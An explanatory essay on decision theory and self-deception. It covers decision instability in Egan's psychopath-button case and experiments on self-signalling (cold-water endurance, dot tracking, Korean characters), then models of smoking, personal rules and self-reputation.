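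Paul first calculates that pressing is worth 4.5, so he leans towards it. He then notices this leaning, which makes him more likely to press. Since people who press are mostly psychopaths, he has to revise his probability of being one before he calculates again. If 95% of those who press and 1.25% of those who refrain are psychopaths, his figures change as follows.

| Paul's probability of pressing | His probability of being a psychopath | U(press) |
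|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 8.6 |
| 4% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 8.4% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | −12 |
| 50% | 48% | −42.9 |
| 100% | 95% | −94.5 |

Once Paul thinks it 20% likely that he will press, pressing looks bad and he becomes less inclined to do it. As he becomes surer that he will refrain, he also becomes surer that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks attractive again. Philosophers call this decision instability. *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a post by Wolfgang Schwarz, points out that under CDT Paul cannot settle on either act, because deciding on one makes the other look better.

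Whether he settles at all depends on how strongly he reacts. Suppose he raises his probability of the better-looking act by half a percentage point for every point of advantage he sees in it. His probability of pressing goes from 4% to 6.25%, then to about 7.3%, and gradually rises to 8.4%, where the acts look equally good. If he changes it by two percentage points instead, it goes from 4% to 13%, falls to 3.4%, rises to 13.6%, and swings more widely each time. Skyrms's rule makes the change continuous, with a speed proportional to the advantage, and a Paul who follows it reaches the equilibrium of 8.4% from any starting point. A causal reasoner who deliberates about Newcomb's problem in the same way never stops at an intermediate probability, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 throughout.

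### What to do at the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, Paul thinks there is an 8.4% chance that he will press the button, and pressing and not pressing are both worth 0 to him. CDT therefore gives him no reason to prefer either, and its defenders disagree about what he should do.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that rational people should not be able to foresee that they will regret their decisions. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song. One of his arguments is that we should take the advice of a friend who shares our values and initial beliefs but has since learned more, and our later selves are often such friends. Arntzenius uses the maxim against EDT. He imagines a woman who types her choice in Newcomb's problem into a computer and then sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. Whatever she sees, she will wish she had asked for both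 boxes, and a follower of EDT knows this when she asks for one.

The button also makes decisions unstable for causal reasoners. If Paul decides to press, he will wish he hadn't, and if he decides to refrain, he will think he has probably missed a benefit. Arntzenius considers this instability a real problem for CDT and develops a "deliberational" theory to avoid it. In that theory, deliberation can end in a mixed decision, which for Paul would give pressing a probability of 8.4%.

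Joyce thinks regret matters less. In his view, an agent who has used all her evidence may choose something she knows she will regret, so Paul may pick either act at the equilibrium. Schwarz's post considers the idea that decision theory should recommend a state of mind in such cases, and that the right state for Paul is indecision. Brad Armendt, whose view Huttegger summarizes, also lets an agent cut deliberation short if she must. This is sensible in general, but if Paul has time for only one calculation, he gets 4.5 and presses, which Egan found irrational.

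Picking also looks dangerous, since a Paul who picks pressing immediately goes from valuing it at 0 to valuing it at −94.5. How much this matters depends on how he picks. If he uses a lottery with an 8.4% chance of selecting pressing, he learns nothing about his character from the result. His probability of being a psychopath stays at 1/11, and pressing really is worth 0 to him. But if he acts on a sudden impulse of a kind that psychopaths feel more often, the impulse is evidence he had not yet used. By Joyce's standard, he should then stop and calculate again, provided he notices the impulse before he presses.

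Huttegger discusses this kind of leftover evidence in connection with Newcomb's problem. Skyrms had found that followers of EDT who reflect on their own beliefs and desires can get stuck between taking one box and taking both. As they become surer of taking one box, the act gives them less evidence about the million, until the two acts look equally good. Huttegger replies that they should keep reflecting as long as their act would still give them any evidence, because more reflection may uncover it. If reflection uncovers all of it, they take both boxes. If some of it is never uncovered, something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing what they do, and Huttegger says they are not acting "with integrity".

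The same distinction applies to Paul. If he has already learned through reflection everything that pressing the button could reveal, EDT and CDT give pressing the same value, and he need not fear that his choice will reveal something bad about him. If he hasn't, he still learns about himself partly by observing what he does, and he has good reason to fear the button.

Perhaps Paul should stay undecided. In practice this amounts to refraining, as Egan wanted, but only because nothing happens unless he presses the button. Suppose instead that a machine will kill all psychopaths at noon unless Paul cancels it, and that only a psychopath would let it run. The probabilities and payoffs are the same as before, but if Paul is still undecided at noon, the machine will run. A causal theorist who wants to say that he should cancel it needs another argument.

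### Repairing EDT instead

Dohrn starts from EDT, which gives the right answer about the button, and tries to stop it from giving the wrong one in cases like the smoking gene. He uses an example from Price with the same structure, in which a hidden bodily state gives Coco both a craving for chocolate and migraines. Dohrn argues that Coco can tell in advance that EDT's comparison will mislead him, because EDT gives the hidden state different probabilities depending on which act he chooses, though he knows that his choice cannot affect it.

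Dohrn's remedy is to give the hidden state the same probability under every option, for this decision only. By default, he uses the average of the conditional probabilities. In his example, a migraine is worth −100 and chocolate 1, and the probability of the hidden state is 0.9 if Coco eats and 0.2 if he abstains. Ordinary EDT values eating at −89 and abstaining at −20. Using the average of 0.55 for both options changes these values to −54 and −55, so eating becomes the better option.

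For Paul, the average of 0.95 and 0.0125 is about 0.48, so pressing is worth −42.9. He doesn't press, because even with equal probabilities he can be killed only if he presses. The same rule therefore gives the popular answer in both cases, which neither standard theory seems to do.

However, Paul's decision depends heavily on the choice of the average. If he used his overall probability of 0.05 for both acts, he would press, and Dohrn rejects that figure partly because it leads him to press. The average also depends on how we count the options. Suppose we list twenty ways of refraining, such as sitting down or leaving the room, each with a probability of 0.0125 that Paul is a psychopath. The average over all twenty-one options is then 0.057, and pressing is worth 3.7. Paul should now press, even though the danger is the same as before.

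Dohrn allows an agent who fears disaster to give the higher figure more weight, and even to use 0.95 for every option. This protects Paul however we count, but the result then depends on his caution, and the theory does not specify how much caution is rational.

Price had defended EDT in another way. If Coco gives up chocolate only to avoid bad news, he belongs to an unusual group of abstainers, and he has no idea how many of them have the hidden state. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat. The worry is that Paul could use the same argument to ignore the correlation and press the button. Dohrn answers that Paul doesn't need to know how many of the people who refrain out of fear are psychopaths, because the button won't kill him if he doesn't press it, whatever his motives or type.

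### May Paul ignore his own leaning?

So far we have assumed that Paul can assign a probability to pressing the button while he is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that agents can do this, a view Levi sums up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, reconstruct an argument for the slogan from the work of Frank Ramsey, who measured beliefs by the bets that people would accept. We can find out how likely Paul thinks rain is by offering him a bet on it. But a bet that pays him $50 if he presses the button gives him a reason to press it, so we can't learn from his answer how likely he thought he was to do so. Someone else can still predict his choice. Liu and Price imagine a digital assistant that forecasts its owner's choices from his records, and Paul's might well put the chance that he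 presses the button at 4%. But when someone asks Paul what he is going to do, he will normally consider what he ought to do.

If Levi is right, we may not be able to state Egan's case at all. Paul's chance of being a psychopath is 5% overall, 95% if he presses and 1.25% if he refrains, and together these figures imply a 4% chance that he presses. Anyone who rejects the 4% must also reject one of the other three. Without the 5%, the causal formula cannot be applied. EDT still can be, because it uses only the conditional figures, and Ramsey thought that one could have these without a definite probability for the act.

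The alternative is to drop the conditional figures. Ramsey also wrote that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to anything in the past. Huttegger notes that this would make EDT and CDT agree about Newcomb's problem. It would do the same for the button, provided that Paul's character was fixed before he chose. Pressing would not raise his estimate of how likely he is to be a psychopath, so he should press under both theories. But he would have to believe that his own pressing is no sign of psychopathy even though nearly everyone who presses is a psychopath, and all 38 psychopaths who press could reason the same way.

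Joyce takes a less extreme position. He thinks that agents have beliefs about what they are about to do, but that they may legitimately ignore their evidence about it, a principle he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. He regards a decision as a self-fulfilling belief, so if Paul makes up his mind to press, his belief that he will press is justified, however unlikely it was before. Paul may therefore ignore the 4%. This is compatible with Joyce's demand that Paul use all his evidence, because the freedom applies to what Paul will do and not to whether he is a psychopath. Once Paul leans towards the button, he has to take account of what this suggests about him. Ignoring the 4% changes little anyway, since under Skyrms's rule he reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

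Joyce also calls it "always fallacious" to reason that one should do something because one is likely, or unlikely, to do it. Paul's first calculation comes close to this. He is unlikely to press, so he is probably not a psychopath, so he should press. Joyce can reply that the probability of pressing does not appear in the formula for U and matters only as evidence of what the button would do. That is a fair answer for the process as a whole, but it does not justify the initial figure of 4.5. Liu and Price compare relying on a prediction of one's own choice to sitting on a stool with a leg that may collapse. If Paul presses because he was so unlikely to press, his act undermines the prediction he relied on.

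Liu and Price think the dispute between Joyce and Levi is largely about words. Ramsey would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about one's coming choice, and both agree that it does not rest on ordinary evidence. They add that once an agent has formed an intention, even a partial one, Ramsey can allow beliefs based on it. Paul can therefore form a weak intention to press, notice it, and revise his opinion of himself before he takes the next step.

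## The cold-water experiment

Paul and the agent with the two boxes are imaginary, and the evidence about them is mostly philosophers' opinions about what they should do. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) studied what real people do when an act would be good news but cause nothing good. In the first of their two experiments (the second was about voting), 38 undergraduates put a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in.

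Each student kept an arm under water until the pain became intolerable. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the cover story, which the medical setting made more believable. After the first immersion, the experimenters told the students that some people are born with a heart condition that makes life shorter and less pleasant, and that it can be diagnosed by how exercise changes tolerance for cold. They showed the students charts of life expectancy for each type of heart. They told some students that a bad heart increases tolerance after exercise, and the others that a bad heart reduces it. Every student then rode an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the immersion.

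Telling the two groups opposite stories was a good precaution, because practice, numbness and tiredness can all change how long people can bear cold water but should affect both groups alike. If the groups change in opposite directions, the likely cause is what they heard about hearts.

Students who thought that longer times were a sign of health tended to endure the cold water longer than before, and students who thought the reverse tended to give up sooner. The philosopher Alfred Mele reports in *Real Self-Deception* (1998) that most of them denied having tried to change the result. A sizeable minority admitted it, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec add that these students were pessimistic about their hearts. According to second-hand reports, the average rise was 11.84 seconds, the average fall was 7.63 seconds, and 29 of the 38 students denied trying to change the result. These figures are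 less certain than the direction of the change.

### How a forced result loses its message

Suppose a student has heard that healthy people last longer in cold water after exercise, and she counts 45 seconds as a good result. Half of all students have healthy hearts. The natural limit is at least 45 seconds for 80% of the healthy students and 20% of the others. If nobody tries to influence the test, she should put her chance of having a healthy heart at 80% after a good result and 20% after a bad one.

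If half of the students who would fall short force themselves to last 45 seconds, whichever heart they have, then 90% of the healthy students and 60% of the others get a good result. A good result is then weaker evidence of a healthy heart than it was, while a bad result is still as strong evidence against one as before.

| Share of those who would fall short who hold on anyway | Chance of a healthy heart after a good result | Chance after a bad result |
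|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 60% | 20% |
| All | 50% | Nobody gets a bad result |

These conclusions hold for an onlooker who sees only the time on the clock. A student who gritted her teeth, and knows it, also knows that she would have fallen short without the effort. Her chance of a healthy heart is therefore 20%, the same as if she had taken her arm out. Her natural limit screens off the time on the clock, much as the craving screened off smoking in the tickle defence, so even EDT gives her no reason to hold on for the sake of the news. If she reasoned causally, she would count any relief she felt afterwards as a benefit of holding on, but she can't expect any, because she will think no better of her heart.

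Holding on helps her peace of mind only if she later overlooks that she did it for that reason, and it is hard to see how she could plan to overlook this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* calls this the dynamic paradox: someone who intends to deceive herself seems bound to fail because she knows what she is doing.

The student can go on believing the good news about her heart if she denies, to herself as well as to the experimenter, that she made an effort to get it. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman called this effort denial in a 2014 paper. It is consistent with the finding that students who admitted trying were pessimistic about their hearts, as the calculation implies they should have been, while the others were hopeful. But this does not prove that denial made the others hopeful, because a student who was confident of her health for some other reason would have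 had less cause to suspect herself of cheating.

The cold-water task may make it unusually easy for people to deny that they made an effort. Most people think they have no voluntary control over their heart or their pain threshold, so a student can tell herself that she could not have deliberately changed how long she kept her arm in the water. Quattrone and Tversky suggested this, and Mele quotes them with approval. The student's reasoning is mistaken, because taking her arm out is voluntary even if the pain is not. Mele thinks that a student who badly wants a healthy heart may dwell on what she cannot control and pay less attention to how much the water hurts.

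### Whether the deniers knew

Quattrone and Tversky went further and claimed that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to shift their times but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. They took this idea of self-deception from the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, who say that a self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs at once and have a motive for staying unaware of one of them.

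Mele argues that the experiment gives no evidence of the second, hidden belief. To explain a denier's behavior, we need only suppose that she wanted a healthy heart and thought that keeping her arm in the water longer would be a sign of one. That desire and that belief could keep her arm in the water without her believing, at any level, that she was trying to influence the test. He compares her to a woman who goes to law school because she longs for her parents' love, but who sincerely thinks that she simply wants to be a lawyer. We need not suppose that this woman has an unconscious true belief about her motives. On Mele's account, the deniers are still self-deceived, because their wish for good news led them to a false belief about what they were doing.

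Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that motivated bias is not enough to explain the result. A biased person may give too much weight to convenient evidence, but these students produced the evidence themselves. To lengthen a student's time in the water, some part of her mind must have registered the difference between her natural limit and the limit she displayed.

That reply seems too strong. A student has to stay in longer than she would have without the story about hearts, but she doesn't need to estimate, even unconsciously, how long that would have been. The pain grows gradually, and she has to decide when to call it intolerable. If she just applies that word more strictly, her time goes up. The students' times and their answers to a question about trying are compatible with either view.

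Better evidence for contradictory beliefs would come from a single response that expresses both. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that a stroke patient provided one. He seemed unaware of everything on his left and denied seeing targets there, but he denied them much faster than he reported an empty display, and about as fast as he found targets on his right. If he had noticed nothing, he should have kept searching. The result is striking, but it comes from one man with brain damage. Gur and Sackeim's own evidence is weaker. People in their studies who failed to recognize a recording of their own voice often showed a skin response typical of recognition. But as Mele points out, the skin may respond to a voice when the person has formed no belief about it, and another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances.

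Researchers also disagree about why minds would work this way. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people who are unaware of their deceptions deceive others better because they don't sweat or croak. Mele answers that a hidden true belief might still make them sweat, so Trivers's theory works better if they have no such belief. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest another reason. Somebody writing a dissertation must reward herself for a day's progress long before she knows whether she will finish. If she went by her feelings and intentions, she could reward herself without making progress. If the part of her that gives the reward has access only to her actions, it is harder to fool, but she can still fool it by doing things for show.

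The decision theories' verdicts depend on whether the student has the evidence about her effort. If Quattrone and Tversky are right, she has it and fails to use it, so her optimism is irrational and neither theory supports it. If Mele is right, she may be more like Stalnaker's smoker, who cannot find out by introspection what causes his choice. The time on the clock could then be news to her, and EDT could favor holding on to get that news. But this requires her to consider holding on as an option without noticing that she would be doing it for the news.

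### Taking an intervention for an observation

A gardener who turns on her sprinkler and concludes that it must be summer has intervened, but she reasons as if she had only observed the sprinkler running. The deniers may have made the same mistake. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explain one kind of self-deception this way. They argue that people sometimes intervene and then choose to treat what they did as an observation, because this supports a flattering diagnosis. People can do this only if the situation is vague enough to fit both descriptions.

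The three researchers tested this in four experiments in which people tracked dots. They told all participants to go as fast as they could, but told some that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants who wanted to believe they were intelligent therefore had a motive to speed up or slow down, depending on what they had been told, much as the students in the cold-water experiment had a motive to change their performance. Participants received feedback on their speed in either vague terms or precise values.

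Sloman and colleagues found self-deception only when the feedback was vague. This makes sense if people have to hide their effort from themselves. Someone told she was "fairly fast" can take that as a description of her natural speed. An exact figure is easier to compare with what she knows she can do, so she is more likely to notice a suspicious jump. Pain is similarly vague, since no fixed point separates bearable from unbearable cold.

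They also found that the diagnosticity of the feedback, meaning how much it could reveal, made no difference. This is a problem for the simple view that people act to get news, because we would expect more informative feedback to tempt them more. Perhaps participants responded to whether the news was good without considering how reliable it was. If so, they were not weighing evidence as EDT prescribes, even if they acted to get a good sign.

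### Guessing at Korean characters

The students in the water had nothing to lose by a false result, apart from some extra discomfort in one of the groups. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to know whether people would pay for good news, and keep doing so over many trials. They recruited 85 students at Princeton University who did not know Korean and showed them 100 Korean characters, one at a time. The students had to say whether each character looked more male or more female, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The right answer was the one most people in a previous group had given, and each right answer earned two cents.

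In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a different order. This time they guessed the sex of each character before it appeared, which they could do only at random, and then classified the character once they saw it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents. There was also a $40 bonus for the three best performers, based on the accuracy of their classifications in one group and of their guesses in the other. The students got no feedback until the end.

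Suppose a student has guessed "male" and then sees a character that looks female to her. If she says so, she has to accept that her guess was probably wrong. If she calls the character male, she can feel that she is doing well, but her guess is no more accurate, because other people's opinions have already determined the answer. Her classification is also more likely to be wrong.

Students did tend to classify characters in line with their guesses. When a guess contradicted their classification from the first phase, they often changed the classification to match. Some changes are to be expected from people who are unsure, so the comparison to make is with how often they changed their minds when the guess had agreed with their first opinion. Converted into rates, the results come to this:

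| Bonus for the best | Changed their classification when the guess agreed with it | Changed it when the guess disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 22% | 40% |
| Guesses | 16% | 49% |

The gap was 18 percentage points in the first group and 33 in the second, so a prize for good guesses made students more inclined to confirm them. When students were analysed individually, 53% of the classification group showed a statistically significant bias towards their guesses, compared with 73% of the other group.

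The loss of money was small. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec put 30 students in a "high" group, whose bias was significant at the 0.001 level. Their accuracy fell from 66.2% in the first phase to 62.8% in the second, a loss of between three and four characters in a hundred, or about seven cents. A student whose bonus depended on her classifications also reduced her chance of winning $40, but one whose bonus depended on guesses gave up little more than the seven cents. The experiment shows that people will pay something for a pleasant belief, but not whether they would pay much.

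The students with the strongest bias do not seem to have acquired the belief. They confirmed their guesses 76% of the time but became no more confident after doing so, whereas the 20 students with a moderate bias confirmed theirs 63% of the time and did become more confident. Across all the students, confirming a guess raised confidence most for those who did so about 65% of the time. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that a person may not notice a rate slightly above half, but that nobody can believe she guesses a coin toss correctly three times in four.

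They say the high group still went on confirming because of an asymmetry like the one in our cold-water table. Once a student suspects herself, a good result tells her little, but a bad one is still bad news. She confirms her guess to avoid admitting a mistake, which leaves her some possibility of winning. In support of this, students in the high group lost a little confidence when they contradicted a guess, though the effect was only marginally significant.

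Boredom could also explain much of this. A student who has stopped caring about the characters may just repeat her guess. Her answers would be quick, less accurate than before and not very confident, which fits the high group's confirming answers fairly well. She would also have more reason to stop caring if her bonus depended on guesses, since a careful classification was then worth only two cents. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite the high group's greater accuracy in the first phase as a sign of motivation, but that phase came before the guessing and the bonus. Boredom explains the moderate group less well, since repeating a random guess gave them no reason to become more confident. The evidence for successful self-deception therefore comes mainly from 20 students. Nobody measured awareness directly, so the claim that the moderate group was less aware of its bias than the high group is inferred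 from how often each group confirmed its guesses.

### Other explanations of the cold water

The students may have been trying to impress the experimenters, without deceiving themselves. A wish to look healthy can explain the results, and so can a wish to help by producing the result they would expect from the charts. A wish to look tough cannot, because one group gave up sooner than before. Students who wanted to look healthy or be helpful would also have reason to deny trying, since a forced result would impress nobody. The pessimism of the students who admitted trying counts slightly against this explanation, because it suggests that at least some students took the test to be about themselves and cared about the result. In the Korean experiment, a student could not raise her score by confirming her guesses, so it is less clear whom she would have been trying to impress.

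Alternatively, the students may have confused a sign of a healthy heart with a cause of one. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous student notes, describes people as behaving as if they could change their type of heart. Some may have vaguely thought so, as people sometimes feel that endurance must be good for them. But a student who really believed that holding on would improve her heart would have had no reason to hide the effort, and she should have been hopeful after making it. The students who admitted making an effort were the gloomy ones. They at least seem to have understood that forcing the result would neither show that their hearts were healthy nor make them healthier.

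The students who denied trying to stay in longer may also have been telling the truth. Expectations can change how much something hurts. If a student assumed she was healthy and had heard that healthy people feel the cold less after exercise, the water may have felt less painful to her the second time. She would then have stayed in until her natural limit, as the experimenters asked, but that limit would have come later. She would not have chosen the longer time because it suggested good health, and the experiment would show the effect of suggestion. The times alone cannot rule this out. Some students admitted trying, so this explanation cannot apply to everyone, but it may apply to many of those who denied it.

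The Korean characters might similarly have come to look male to students who had guessed "male", but Mijović-Prelec and Prelec doubt that this explains the most biased students' answers. Those students confirmed their guesses quickly, whereas a biased second look at a character should have taken time. The more ambiguous characters should also have been the easiest to see differently, but their classifications were not much more likely to change.

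The cold-water experiment was also small, with 38 students divided between two stories, and the comparison between deniers and admitters is smaller still. If the second-hand figure of 29 deniers is right, there were nine admitters, and that group's result would have changed by 22 percentage points if two of them had judged their hearts differently. The dot-tracking and Korean experiments support the general idea that people adjust their behavior slightly towards what would be good news. But neither involved cold water or a threat to anybody's health, so they are not direct replications and do not show how large or reliable the original effect was.

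## The smoker's next cigarette

The students in the cold-water experiment wanted good news about their hearts, which nothing they did could change. Someone trying to quit smoking wants good news about her future behavior, and it is less clear whether her choices can change that. Prelec quotes an example from *Beyond discounting* by Monterosso and Ainslie (1999), in which such a smoker craves a cigarette. An angel whispers to her that, whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on. Turning the cigarette down then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette is harmless and she may as well enjoy it. So she has a reason to abstain only while her future is in doubt, even though the cigarette is no worse for her lungs then.

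The smoker could use the two-boxers' dominance argument to justify smoking the cigarette. The argument is sound if her future is as fixed as the angel makes it, but not if smoking today makes her more likely to smoke tomorrow, perhaps by discouraging her. Monterosso and Ainslie conclude that the choice matters "as precedent", which allows for such an effect. Prelec treats her future smoking as a condition that the cigarette reveals but does not cause.

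Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, describe the same puzzle in dieting, where a single salad won't make anyone slim. They answer that how much an act reveals about a person need not be proportional to its stakes. Someone who takes a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking shows that she is a thief as much as if she had taken the whole plate. But the act has to be free of outside pressure. A smoker who smoked at gunpoint, or to please a host, would have less reason to lose hope of quitting.

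### The model

In Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec's model, a person whose actual type is θ chooses the act x with the highest total utility:

Total utility of x = u(x, θ) + Σ p(t|x) · V(t)

The first term is outcome utility, the act's value to a person of her type apart from any news it gives her. The second is diagnostic utility, where t runs over the types she might be, V(t) is how pleased or upset she would be to discover that she is type t, and p(t|x) is the probability she gives to t after seeing herself do x. (This V is unrelated to the V of evidential decision theory.) Her type affects her choice through the first term, but she cannot learn it by introspection.

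What an act reveals depends on which types would do it, which in turn depends partly on what the act reveals. Bodner and Prelec therefore look for an equilibrium, in which people's choices are consistent with the conclusions they draw from them. Each person chooses the act that gives someone of her type the most total utility. If she sees herself do x, she gives positive probability only to types for which x is the best act, and she weights those types by Bayes' rule.

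Prelec applies the model to the smoker. Her type is whether she will quit for good or smoke for the rest of her life. Discovering that she will quit is worth 2 to her, and discovering that she won't is worth 0. The cigarette itself is worth 1 to her if she will quit and 3 if she won't, perhaps because a chronic appetite for nicotine causes both the craving now and the smoking later.

Suppose only lasting smokers take the cigarette. A person who will quit then gets 2 from the good news if she abstains and 1 from the cigarette if she smokes, so she abstains. A lasting smoker could get the same good news by abstaining, but the cigarette is worth 3 to her, so she smokes. These choices match what we supposed, so the equilibrium is separating, and one cigarette is enough to reveal the smoker's type.

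An analyst can predict this outcome with confidence, as Prelec says, only if the smoker has enough doubt about quitting. Suppose instead that she is 80% sure she will quit, and that everyone in her position smokes one last cigarette, whether or not they will quit. Smoking it then reveals nothing about which type she is. A person who will quit gets 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.6 from smoking and at most 2 from abstaining, so she smokes. The lasting smoker does too, so this is also an equilibrium. Whether a confident quitter smokes a last cigarette therefore depends on what she thinks it reveals about her.

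### Discounting one's own good behavior

If the good news is worth 4 and the smoker thinks she is as likely to quit as not, the types no longer separate. If abstaining proved that she will quit, a lasting smoker would also abstain, because she would prefer the news, worth 4, to the cigarette, worth 3. But everyone abstaining cannot last either, because abstaining would then leave her belief at 0.5, which is worth only 2, and lasting smokers would smoke instead.

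In equilibrium, lasting smokers abstain one time in three. Of 60 smokers, 30 will quit, and all of these abstain. Of the 30 lasting smokers, 10 abstain and 20 smoke. So 30 of the 40 abstainers will quit, and anyone who abstains should put her chance of quitting at 0.75. That belief is worth 0.75 · 4 = 3, the same as the cigarette is worth to a lasting smoker, so she is indifferent between smoking and abstaining.

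| Value of the good news | Lasting smokers who abstain | Chance of quitting after abstaining | Chance of quitting after smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | One in three | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | Two in three | 60% | 0% |
| 6 or more | All | 50% | 0%, if anyone smoked |

The more the smoker wants the good news, the less of it she gets from abstaining. She knows she would abstain partly to get the news, so she discounts her good behavior as she would that of a stranger trying to impress her. Across all 60 smokers, beliefs still average 0.5, as they did before anyone chose. Prelec and Bodner conclude that fully rational self-signallers cannot improve their self-image on average. Such smokers give up the pleasure of some cigarettes without raising their average self-esteem, though they may gain in health, which the formula leaves out.

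This is the rational inference rule. Under what Prelec calls the face-value rule, a person doesn't realize that she acts for the sake of good news, so she interprets her act as if outcome utility alone had produced it. With Prelec's figures, outcome utility alone would lead both types to smoke, so it isn't obvious what an abstainer should conclude. Suppose, however, that people who will quit now find cigarettes mildly unpleasant, with a utility of −1. The rational equilibrium stays the same, since they abstained anyway. But under the face-value rule, abstaining now looks like proof that one will quit. Since the good news is worth 4, every lasting smoker abstains and feels certain that she will quit.

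The face-value rule makes people behave better today but gives half of them a false belief. Prelec and Bodner suspect that people reason in roughly this way, because their opinions of themselves tend to be too high. Bénabou and Henkel reach a similar view from experiments in which people who remember good news better than bad end up with inflated beliefs about their intelligence. This evidence is indirect, because other biases can also inflate people's opinions of themselves. A person could also err in the other direction, by acting on her desires alone and then suspecting herself of ulterior motives. Prelec and Bodner call this paranoid self-scrutiny and doubt that it is common.

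### Rules

In the last row of the table, the good news matters so much that everyone abstains. Prelec describes such a pooling equilibrium as a rule, since it requires the same act from a person whatever her underlying desires. Keeping the rule doesn't change her self-image, but breaking it would badly damage it, much as a Calvinist could prove his damnation by sinning but could never prove his election. Prelec and Bodner give the example of a compulsive hand-washer, who isn't convinced by washing that her hands are clean but would be sure they were dirty if she didn't wash.

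What a person wants to believe also affects how bad a lapse is. Prelec and Bodner imagine two men, Tom and Harry, each tempted by a casual affair. The temptation is the sum of a lasting appetite and the attraction of the moment, and neither man can tell the two apart. Each part is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tom dislikes having the appetite at all, but Harry minds only how often he will give in. We can calculate what each man concludes if he gives in whenever temptation exceeds 1, which happens half the time, and what he concludes if he gives in only when it exceeds 1.5, which happens one time in eight.

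| How often he gives in | Tom's estimate of his appetite after resisting | After a lapse | Harry's forecast of giving in next time after resisting | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 67% |
| One time in eight | 0.45 | 0.83 | 10% | 33% |

Strict standards reassure Harry, because even after a lapse he expects to behave well most of the time. They make things worse for Tom, because he learns little from resisting now that it is routine, while a lapse means his appetite was strong enough to overcome a strict standard. People who worry about what they are like, rather than what they will do, therefore seem more likely to get trapped by their own rules.

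The model may also explain why resolving to abstain is easier than abstaining. Suppose the good news is again worth 2, and the smoker must commit in advance to accepting or refusing a cigarette that she has an even chance of being offered. The cigarette counts for half as much because she may never be offered it, but she gets the full good news as soon as she resolves to refuse. Halving the desire has the same effect as doubling the news, so one lasting smoker in three resolves to abstain. If the resolution isn't binding and she is offered the cigarette, she smokes it. A smoker who foresaw this would get little comfort from resolving, but Prelec and Bodner assume that people don't foresee it.

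### Lapses as precedents

Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied self-control since the 1970s, explains personal rules differently. A personal rule is a promise to oneself, such as never smoking before dinner, that no one else enforces. Monterosso and Ainslie (2009) start from evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. A delayed reward's value is roughly its immediate value divided by one plus a multiple of the delay, so it rises steeply as the reward gets close.

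Suppose a cigarette is worth 4 immediately, abstaining is worth 7 a day later, and a smoker divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. Smoking today is worth 4 to her and abstaining today is worth 3.5, so she wants to smoke. Smoking tomorrow is worth 2 to her now and abstaining tomorrow is worth 2.33, so she plans to abstain tomorrow. But the next day the values are 4 and 3.5 again, and she smokes. If she instead makes one choice for today and the next two days, smoking is worth 4 + 2 + 1.33 = 7.33 and abstaining is worth 3.5 + 2.33 + 1.75 = 7.58, so she abstains.

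Monterosso and Ainslie found that rats also wait longer for a larger reward when each choice fixes the outcome of three trials. The rats couldn't reverse their choice, but a smoker can decide for three days and change her mind on the second, so the arithmetic explains why she would want a rule but not why she keeps it. They propose that she eventually notices that if she breaks April's resolution, she has no reason to believe in May's. Her expectation of not smoking in May then comes to depend on not smoking now, and she treats each cigarette as a test of whether she will keep her resolutions.

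They name three threats to such a rule, which we can match to the angel's messages. An underconfident smoker thinks she will smoke in future whatever she does now, and an overconfident one thinks she will quit regardless. In either case, she no longer treats this cigarette as evidence of whether she will smoke in future. The third threat is rationalization, in which she finds a reason why this cigarette doesn't count. They discuss the saying "one drink is a thousand drinks" in connection with twelve-step programs, and interpret it as a protection against overconfidence.

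An experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested whether people link their choices in this way. For each participant, they first found a smaller immediate sum of money that he or she preferred to a larger sum in six days. This preference reversed when both sums were further off. They then told participants that the same choice would come up four more times, and that they could choose differently each time. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) reports that 33% switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, 46% switched, but the difference from 33% was not statistically significant. When participants had to make all five choices at once, 84% switched.

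The 33% is the important figure, because these people could have taken the money now and been patient later. Some may have been nearly indifferent and switched by chance. Others may have found five large rewards more impressive than one. So the result fits the idea of precedent, but it does not show that participants worried about what they would learn about themselves.

### A reputation with oneself

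Bénabou and Tirole give a fuller account of why a lapse makes the next one more likely. In their model, a person's type is her strength of will. On each of two days, she first decides whether to try to abstain. If she tries, a craving comes, and she either holds out or gives in. If only today mattered, a strong-willed person would still hold out and a weak-willed one would give in. The next morning she remembers what she did, but not how strong her will felt. She tries again only if she is confident enough that her will is strong, so remembering a lapse can lead her not to try on the second day.

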